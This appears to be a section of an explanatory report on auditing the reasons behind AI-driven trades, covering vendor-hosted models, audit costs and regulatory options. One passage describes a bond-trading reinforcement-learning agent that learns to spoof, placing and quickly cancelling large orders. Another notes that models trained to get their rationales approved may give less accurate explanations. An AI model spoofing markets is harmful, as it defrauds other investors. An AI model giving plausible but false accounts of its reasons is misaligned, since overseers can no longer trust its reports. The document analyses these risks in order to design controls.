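One of FMSB's illustrative cases describes a currency market maker. Language models turn news and analysts' reports into signals, which a second set of models uses to predict prices. Reinforcement learning algorithms then adjust the quotes and execute the trades. Before a trade goes out, automatic controls check its size, its price and the resulting position. Nothing in the sequence checks the reason for the trade. The case only illustrates how such a system could work, so some firms may make this check in practice.

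FMSB says that current trading systems do not run fully autonomously, whereas ESMA reports that some market participants turn AI signals into orders, often with no human involved. They may be describing similar systems, because FMSB emphasises that traders supervise the system and can intervene, while ESMA describes how an individual order comes about. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but she cited FMSB's review, so her remark is not independent evidence.

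Of the systems described earlier, the trading agent in *AllPath* comes closest to a pre-action audit in actual use. Google DeepMind's probes read activations in a live product, but they aren't used to check trades.

### Renting a model

Many firms could not copy Google's approach because they don't run the models they use. In the 2026 UK survey, outside suppliers provided 39 percent of AI systems and 53 percent of those that firms rated highly material. In 2024, outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024).

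A firm that rents a closed language model sends a prompt to the vendor and gets text back, but the activations stay on the vendor's computers. The table shows how this limits an audit. It also covers a broker whose client's model sends orders through the broker's systems.

| Check | Model the firm runs itself | Rented closed model | Client's model, from the broker's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove an input and rerun the model | Yes | Yes | No |
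| Estimate Shapley values from outputs | Yes | Yes, but the firm may pay for every run | No |
| Read the model's full reasoning | Yes, if it writes any | Only if the vendor returns it | Only if the client supplies it |
| Cut short or replace the reasoning | Yes | Only if the vendor allows it | No |
| Use probes, features or activation patching | Yes | No, unless the vendor does it | No |

A firm that rents a model can't read the model's internals, but it can still run the most direct test of whether a memo or an earnings report influenced an order, through the same connection it uses for trading.

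ESMA says that a firm using an outside supplier's algorithm remains fully responsible for following the trading rules and must keep an adequate understanding of how the algorithm works. The firm's contract with the supplier should give it access to data, testing documents and records, and let it suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If the firm can't meet a technical requirement itself, it may rely on a contractual promise from the supplier, but it still answers to the regulator if the supplier breaks that promise.

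American banks face a similar difficulty. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold a model's code, data or methods as proprietary, but still considers it sound practice for a bank to understand the model's design, development data and performance. According to Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a global survey found significant, unresolved friction between financial firms and vendors over who is accountable.

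A vendor can also change a rented model after the firm has tested it. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of the group, which advises on AI in finance, said that vendors often make changes at short notice and that firms have a limited view of how vendors design models and when they update them.

A firm can check for changes to a vendor's model without inspecting its internals. Suppose it runs the same 500 past prompts through the model every morning, and about 10 normally produce a different trading order because the model's answers vary a little. A morning with 40 different orders would be far outside the normal range, and the firm could stop trading and repeat its tests. The firm would know that the model had changed, but not what the vendor had done to it.

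The vendor could run a probe for its customers and return a score with each answer. To train a probe to detect trades based on confidential memos, the vendor would need examples of such trades, which the firm might not want to share. The firm would also have to rely on the vendor's figures for the probe's error rates, or test the probe on its own cases.

The alternative is an open-weight model, which the firm can run and inspect itself. Breeden cites an estimate that open models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones. Some firms might accept that lag in order to read the activations, but a firm whose trades depend on having a better model than its rivals probably would not.

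Brokers have the least access to trading models. Under the EU rules, a broker that lets clients trade through its connection to an exchange must apply its own limits to their orders and is responsible for making sure the clients comply with the trading rules. The broker sees the orders but not the models that produced them. It could ask for a written reason with each order, but it could not rerun the client's model to test whether the reason was true.

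### Secrecy and the cost of going first

A client might also refuse to give reasons because an explanation can reveal its strategy. In the earlier example of a linear model, a share scored 2 on momentum, 1 on cheapness and −0.5 on volatility, and these contributed 4, 1.5 and 0.5 basis points to the forecast. A single explanation that included both sets of numbers would reveal the whole model, because dividing each contribution by its score gives the weights, 2, 1.5 and −1.

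One explanation of a large neural network reveals much less, but thousands might be enough to train a rough copy. A firm can reduce the risk by keeping the checker in-house, although more of its staff would then know how the strategy works.

An in-house audit still has to be worth its cost. In the previous section's example, the audit saved much more than it cost because one of the firm's 200 parent orders was bad each day.

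But one bad order a day is a lot. Over a year of 250 trading days, the firm would wrongly hold about 500 good orders at a cost of $156 each, or $78,000 in total. The detector catches nine out of ten bad orders, and each would have lost $20,000, so auditing a bad order saves $18,000 on average. The audit therefore breaks even at between four and five bad orders a year, or about one in every 11,500 orders, not counting the cost of building it and paying reviewers.

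Few firms are likely to know whether they are above or below that line, because most have never checked the reasons for their trades. The first firm to find out has to pay for the system before it knows whether it needs one. It also slows its trades while its competitors' stay fast, and creates records that a regulator could use against it if a reviewer approves a trade that turns out to be illegal. A firm that stops its program from manipulating prices also protects the investors who would have traded at those prices, so a firm that counts only its own profits may audit too little.

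### Should a rule demand reasons?

FMSB argues that firms should concentrate on monitoring what models produce and on independent limits, because explaining complex models from the inside will run into practical difficulties. Banks and insurers made a similar case to the Bank of England in late 2025. According to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several participants said that validation based on how a model's inputs lead to its outputs was no longer tenable for increasingly complex AI. They preferred testing, monitoring and guardrails. These firms have a financial reason to oppose any requirement to explain trades, since they would have to pay for it, but the evidence on written rationales and sparse autoencoders supports their doubts about explanations.

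Monitoring results works better for some models than for others. FMSB gives the example of a price forecast that feeds an execution algorithm. It may be impossible to tell which inputs produced the forecast, but the firm can compare it with the actual price afterwards. Volume forecasts are just as easy to check. If a model predicts that 10 million shares will trade today and 9.6 million do, the firm knows the error by the evening and will have a good idea of the model's accuracy within weeks. Judging a forecast that a share will gain 6 basis points is much harder and can take more than a thousand trades.

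Results can also mislead. A firm that judged models only by their forecasts might give more money to one that trades on stolen memos.

Another of FMSB's cases is difficult for both approaches. Two market makers trade corporate bonds using agents that learn by trial and reward. One agent might discover that it gets better trades by placing large orders on the other side of the market and quickly cancelling them. That would be spoofing, even though nobody designed the agent to do it. FMSB proposes an independent control that detects forbidden patterns, but a pattern only emerges after several orders. An audit might do no better, since this type of agent writes no rationale and an attribution would show only which market data it had used. The firm would probably learn more by running the agent in a simulated market before deployment and counting its cancelled orders.

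The best argument for a legal requirement is that it would apply to every firm, so none would lose speed to its competitors by auditing its large orders. Customers would also be in a stronger position to demand access from vendors. A rule might also lead firms to catch harmful trades that they have little financial reason to stop.

If the rule required only a written reason, a firm could comply by having a language model write one for every order, and the regulator would receive millions of plausible explanations with no evidence that they were true. Training models to get their reasons approved could make the explanations less accurate. A rule that covered every order would also be impossible to follow in markets where firms compete over microseconds.

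A narrower rule could require a test instead of an explanation. For large parent orders that can wait a few minutes, a firm would save the inputs and the model version, then rerun the model without any forbidden inputs to check that it still proposes the trade. A firm that rents its model could also do this if the vendor kept that version available. The test would miss forbidden information that the firm had not recognised. A trade could also pass even though the model had used a forbidden input, if the permitted inputs were enough to produce the trade on their own. But a supervisor could rerun the test later to check that the firm had reported the result correctly, which is impossible with only a written reason.
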